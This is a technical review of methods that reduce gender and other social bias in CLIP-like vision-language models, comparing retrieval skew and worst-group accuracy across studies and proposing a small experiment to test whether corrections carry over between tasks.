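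| | Chuang and colleagues | Hirota and colleagues, adjectives | Zhang and colleagues | Yeo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 0.206 to 0.102 | | 0.138 to 0.094 | |
| ViT-B/16 | | 0.229 to 0.154 | 0.218 to 0.161 | 0.313 to 0.238 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.206 to 0.200 | | 0.185 to 0.191 | 0.301 to 0.214 |
| ViT-H/14 | | | 0.193 to 0.172 | 0.133 to 0.178 |

On the two base-size encoders, every study found a drop of a quarter to a half. On the larger ones, the results differ even in direction. Yeo and colleagues may have used different weights for ViT-L/14, which could explain why their result is the only clear improvement on that encoder.

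### The SANER re-test

The test by Hirota and colleagues is the most detailed because it separates queries into adjectives such as "clever", occupations such as "nurse" and activities such as "cooking". They also searched PATA, a set of 4,934 ordinary photographs that each show one person. They ran the test to compare their own method, SANER, with older ones. All figures are gender MaxSkew@1000 for ViT-B/16.

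| | FairFace, adjectives | Occupations | Activities | PATA, adjectives | Occupations | Activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.229 | 0.337 | 0.195 | 0.121 | 0.187 | 0.107 |
| Projection | 0.154 | 0.374 | 0.150 | 0.064 | 0.136 | 0.054 |
| Adversarial prompts | 0.123 | 0.299 | 0.200 | 0.067 | 0.165 | 0.102 |
| SANER | 0.089 | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.054 | 0.095 | 0.033 |

The original gain holds for adjectives, the kind of query that Chuang and colleagues used, and on PATA for all three kinds of query. On FairFace, however, the projection made occupation searches more skewed. It also increased racial skew in occupation searches, with MaxSkew rising from 0.574 to 0.753 on FairFace and from 0.286 to 0.438 on PATA. On FACET, gender skew fell for adjectives but rose for occupations and activities. With BLIP, another image-text model, the projection increased gender skew in five of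 six tests.

A missing calibration step could explain some of these failures. Hirota and colleagues give the formula for the plain projection and do not mention calibration. Their example prompts, "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man", do not mention an occupation. In the original experiments on hair colour, leaving the class names out of the calibration pairs lowered worst-group accuracy below that of unmodified CLIP.

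However, the version that Zhang and colleagues describe as calibrated increased gender skew for three of four encoders on UTKFace, another set of labelled faces. Correcting for gender also lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points. A user could avoid that loss by applying the projection only to prompts about people.

To check whether searches still find the right photograph, Lian and colleagues replaced words such as "woman" with "person" in photograph captions, then searched for each photograph by its edited caption. They measured skew against each group's share of the collection instead of an equal share, so a random ranking would score close to zero. On Flickr30K with ViT-L/14, calibrated projection lowered gender skew from 0.203 to 0.143, but the share of captions with the correct photograph in the top five fell from 91.0% to 85.3%. On COCO, skew across combinations of gender and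 skin tone rose slightly, from 0.134 to 0.138, and the top-five rate fell from 83.8% to 75.2%.

Robustness papers do not always include a test on images of people. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that its method raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 44.9% to 79.6% for ResNet-50, although ordinary fine-tuning on the paper's version of the dataset reached 77.1%. Its other benchmarks mostly test whether chatbots report objects that are not in a picture.

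### How the social-bias methods work

The adversarial prompts come from Berg and colleagues, who place a few trainable vectors before a query's words and freeze both encoders. A second network is trained to predict a person's gender from the similarity scores between their photograph and a set of supposedly neutral queries. Training adjusts the vectors to make that prediction fail, while a contrastive loss keeps images matched with their texts.

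According to Hirota and colleagues, the original experiments used only ten neutral concepts, which fits the results in the table. Skew nearly halves for adjectives, the type of query used in training, but changes little for occupations and does not improve for FairFace activities. ImageNet accuracy also falls from 65.4% to 64.1%.

SANER trains on a much wider range of text, about 170,000 COCO captions that mention people. It makes the captions gender-neutral, for example by changing "a woman is eating salad" to "a person is eating salad". It then trains a small network to adjust the neutral caption's embedding until it is equally similar to the embeddings of the "woman" and "man" versions. Two further losses keep the adjusted embeddings close to the originals and matched to their images. Without these two losses, ImageNet accuracy falls from 65.2% to 58.8%.

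Because SANER neutralises only sentences that don't specify gender, it should preserve gender in sentences that do. Hirota and colleagues tested this by using Stable Diffusion to generate images from prompts such as "a photo of a female doctor". All of the images showed a woman when they used SANER, compared with 58% when they used projected text embeddings.

BendVLM, a 2024 method by Walter Gerych and colleagues, tailors its correction to each query instead of using one fixed matrix. An, Jang and colleagues reran it on FairFace with ViT-B/16 in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026). Gender skew was 0.108 for adjectives, 0.102 for occupations and 0.098 for activities, a much smaller variation across query types than for the other methods. The rerun covered only retrieval and did not test how BendVLM classifies hair colour.

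### Lower skew from a worse model

An, Jang and colleagues' own method, DebiasLens, adds a sparse autoencoder to the end of CLIP's image or text encoder. Dreyer and colleagues used a similar autoencoder. DebiasLens finds the autoencoder's neurons that are active for at least 90% of one demographic group but not for the others, and switches off the strongest one for each group. The autoencoder then rebuilds the embedding, and DebiasLens mixes the result with the original.

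This lowered gender skew for adjectives from 0.219 to 0.071 when applied to the text encoder of ViT-B/16. Gender skew also fell for the image encoder, but nearly all of that improvement must come from passing the embeddings through the autoencoder, because switching off random neurons worked almost as well as switching off the gender neurons. With a mix of 60% rebuilt and 40% original embedding, skew was 0.141 with random neurons off and 0.139 with the gender neurons off. Switching off the neurons for age and race had a clearer effect. Age skew was 0.832 with the age neurons off, compared with 0.958 with random ones off.

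An and colleagues also varied the mix and measured accuracy on Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. These are the results for the image encoder.

| Share of rebuilt embedding | Imagenette accuracy | Gender skew on FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.5% | 0.188 |
| 40% | 99.0% | 0.162 |
| 60% | 97.5% | 0.142 |
| 80% | 88.6% | 0.117 |
| 100% | 59.1% | 0.106 |

The model with the lowest skew gets 41% of easy pictures wrong, so it matches the random ranking in the worked example, or at least moves towards it. (The first row should be unmodified CLIP, but its skew does not match the 0.219 reported elsewhere in the paper, so the starting point is uncertain.) The text encoder's skew, by contrast, is lowest at 60%, where Imagenette accuracy is still 98.5%, and rises again as accuracy falls further. Its improvement is therefore much harder to attribute to random ranking.

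Zhang and colleagues propose a combined score that penalises this kind of damage. It is the harmonic mean of ImageNet accuracy $A$ and $e^{-\text{MaxSkew}}$:

$$\mathrm{ABLE}=\frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{A}+e^{\text{MaxSkew}}}$$

A random model has almost no ImageNet accuracy, so its ABLE score is close to zero however balanced its results are. On ViT-L/14, calibrated projection for gender lowers the ABLE score from 79.1% to 77.6%. ABLE cannot replace a worst-group test, because ImageNet accuracy is an average over object classes and a model could maintain it while misclassifying most blond men.

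### Social-bias methods on hair colour

The main experiments on SANER, DebiasLens and the method of Zhang and colleagues do not report worst-group accuracy. Their classification checks use average accuracy on ImageNet or Imagenette. Lian and colleagues come closer to a worst-group evaluation, because they test a social-bias method on CelebA hair colour alongside several robustness methods.

Their method corrects both image and text embeddings without training. Let $a$ be the length of the part of an embedding that lies along the gender directions, and $b$ the length of the rest, with $a^2+b^2=1$. A full projection would remove the first part entirely. Lian and colleagues shorten it to a length $\alpha$ that satisfies

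$$\frac{\alpha}{a}=\frac{1-\alpha a-b\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}}{1-b}$$

The left-hand side is the fraction of the attribute that remains. The right-hand side is the distance the embedding has moved from the original, as a fraction of the distance a full projection would move it. The equation has an exact solution, so the method doesn't have to search for a good setting.

If $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.8, for example, $\alpha$ is 0.24, or 40% of the original length. The fraction approaches 38% for embeddings with very little of the attribute, so the formula keeps roughly two fifths of the attribute.

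The CelebA test divides people by both gender and age, which makes eight groups when combined with hair colour. The table shows F1 (higher is better) and the gap between demographic groups in the class where that gap is largest (lower is better). SFID is a social-bias method that replaces the embedding entries most closely tied to the attribute.

| | ViT-L/14, F1 | ViT-L/14, gap | ResNet-50, F1 | ResNet-50, gap |
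|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 54.0 | 45.0 | 60.7 | 30.0 |
| SFID | 52.8 | 41.6 | 56.4 | 24.9 |
| FairerCLIP | 53.1 | 41.4 | 56.6 | 21.4 |
| Calibrated projection | 50.1 | 42.4 | 55.6 | 24.5 |
| PRISM | 52.9 | 40.6 | 56.3 | 21.8 |
| RoboShot | 52.3 | 40.0 | 55.8 | 21.4 |
| Lian and colleagues | 56.5 | 40.1 | 58.5 | 21.8 |

RoboShot and PRISM, two robustness methods, reduce the gap about as much as the methods designed for social bias. This is some evidence that robustness methods transfer to a fairness measure, at least on a dataset that robustness researchers already use. Lian and colleagues' method stands out for accuracy, raising F1 on ViT-L/14 and losing the least on ResNet-50. Lian and colleagues prove a limit on how far the embeddings can move, but acknowledge that this does not guarantee F1.

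These figures place bounds on worst-group accuracy but do not determine it. The paper defines the gap as the average difference over all pairs of demographic groups, which is inconsistent with its results for ViT-L/14. With four groups, an average of 45.0 would require a largest difference of at least 67.5 points. The paper's other measure, which averages the largest difference over both classes, would then be at least 33.7, but the paper reports 25.1. The figures are consistent if 45.0 is itself the largest difference.

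On that reading, at least one of the eight groups had an accuracy of at most 55.0% before correction and at most 59.9% after Lian and colleagues' method. A smaller gap could mean that this group improved, that the best group got worse, or both. The class names may also be part of the problem. The paper describes the task as "blond vs. non-blond", and in another study the same wording seems to have caused ViT-L/14 to reject most blond women.

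The method had a larger relative effect on searches. With ViT-L/14, it lowered gender skew on Flickr30K by 42%, from 0.203 to 0.118, while the top-five rate fell only from 91.0% to 90.4%. The CelebA gap shrank by 11%. The size of one effect was therefore a poor predictor of the size of the other, but this does not prove that retrieval is easier to correct, because the demographic groups differ between the two tests.

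Two methods from earlier sections also have both worst-group and retrieval-fairness results. FairerCLIP raised worst-group accuracy and reduced FairFace skew in the paper's experiments, but it was trained separately for each task. Locate-Then-Correct raised worst-group accuracy on birds far more than it reduced gender skew in searches. It used different attention heads for the two problems.

### When a correction should carry over

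A classifier compares two prompts and a search uses one, so they respond differently to the same flaw. Let $g$ be 1 for a photograph of a woman and −1 for one of a man, and let $\gamma_c$ be how far the prompt for class $c$ leans towards women. If $h_c$ is the rest of the score, the score for class $c$ is

$$s_c=h_c+g\,\gamma_c$$

For blond hair (class 1) and dark hair (class 0), the classifier depends on

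$$s_1-s_0=(h_1-h_0)+g\,(\gamma_1-\gamma_0)$$

while a search for blond hair ranks by $s_1=h_1+g\gamma_1$ alone. If both prompts lean equally towards women, the leanings cancel in the classifier but still skew the search. If only the blond prompt is neutral, the search is balanced but the classifier still has a gender term from the dark-hair prompt.

The two leanings can also add up. Chuang and colleagues found that one of their hair prompts was more similar to the male prompt than to the female one (0.83 vs. 0.78), while the other was more similar to the female prompt (0.85 vs. 0.77). A correction that makes every prompt about people neutral should help both tasks, but one that only balances two class prompts against each other may help only classification.

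This favours transfer for SANER and for Lian and colleagues' method, provided the hair-colour prompts describe a person without stating their gender. Projections should also carry over between tasks that share an attribute, but there is no reason to expect this when the attributes differ. Removing land and water from a prompt should leave its association with men or women almost unchanged, and removing gender from a bird prompt should do little to its association with land or water.

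As with backgrounds, editing only the text cannot remove gender information that the image encoder has mixed into its representation of hair, so even a neutral prompt gives a skewed ranking.

Methods that train for one task are the least likely to transfer. Last-layer retraining and Project-Probe-Aggregate produce weights for two classes, so they cannot process a query such as "smart person". A contrastive adapter outputs an embedding, which a user could compare with any text. But it is trained only to distinguish the task's classes, and it compresses each image to 128 numbers before producing the embedding. If a hair-colour adapter lowered skew on FairFace, that might only be because it had lost the information CLIP uses to rank faces.

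Adversarial prompts have the opposite limitation because they are trained on scores for neutral queries, where no answer is correct. They already transfer poorly from adjectives to activities. A user could prepend the same vectors to a hair-colour prompt, but the adversarial loss doesn't reward predicting the right hair colour. Where one gender is blond more often, making gender unpredictable from the scores would also reduce accuracy.

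### A minimal cross-test

The existing results do not show whether one corrected model can do well on both measures. A small experiment could answer this by applying each correction unchanged to every test.

OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 would be enough to start with. Hirota and colleagues' retrieval results are for ViT-B/16, many of the worst-group results are for ViT-L/14, and the projection seems to work differently on the two sizes. The methods tested for gender correction should include calibrated projection, Lian and colleagues' method, SANER, adversarial prompts and a contrastive adapter trained on CelebA. Calibrated projection should also run once with background prompts. As a control, another version of it should remove the same number of random directions from the text embeddings.

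Each corrected model would then face the same three tests. The table shows what the mechanisms predict for the projections.

| Correction | Waterbirds worst-group accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | FairFace gender skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Higher | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Gender | Unchanged | Higher | Lower |
| Random directions | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

If removing random directions lowers the skew as much as removing gender does, as happened with the DebiasLens image encoder, the drop is weak evidence that removing gender in particular helps. If the gender correction lowers skew but leaves accuracy on CelebA unchanged, its benefit is specific to searches.

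The researchers should choose the prompts before seeing any results. For hair colour, "a photo of a celebrity with blond hair" and "a photo of a celebrity with dark hair" would match common practice, and a second run with "non-blond hair" instead of "dark hair" would show how much the results depend on wording. For FairFace, they could reuse Hirota and colleagues' adjectives, occupations and activities and report each type separately. They should choose all settings on validation data and use the same settings in every test.

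The results should include the accuracy of every group for classification and, for searches, MaxSkew for the top 100 and top 1,000 images next to the MaxSkew of a random ranking. Caption searches on Flickr30K would show whether the model can still find the right picture, and queries such as "a photo of a female doctor" would show whether it still uses gender when the query specifies it.

Both measures should also use the same photographs. A sample of 180 people from each CelebA group would have equal numbers of blond men and women, so a search for blond hair should return equal shares of each. With only 180 blond men, worst-group accuracy would have a standard error of about three percentage points. Methods that do not train on CelebA could be tested on its training photographs instead, which include 1,387 blond men and would cut the error to about one point. FACET labels both gender and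 hair colour, so it could provide a second check on people who are not celebrities.
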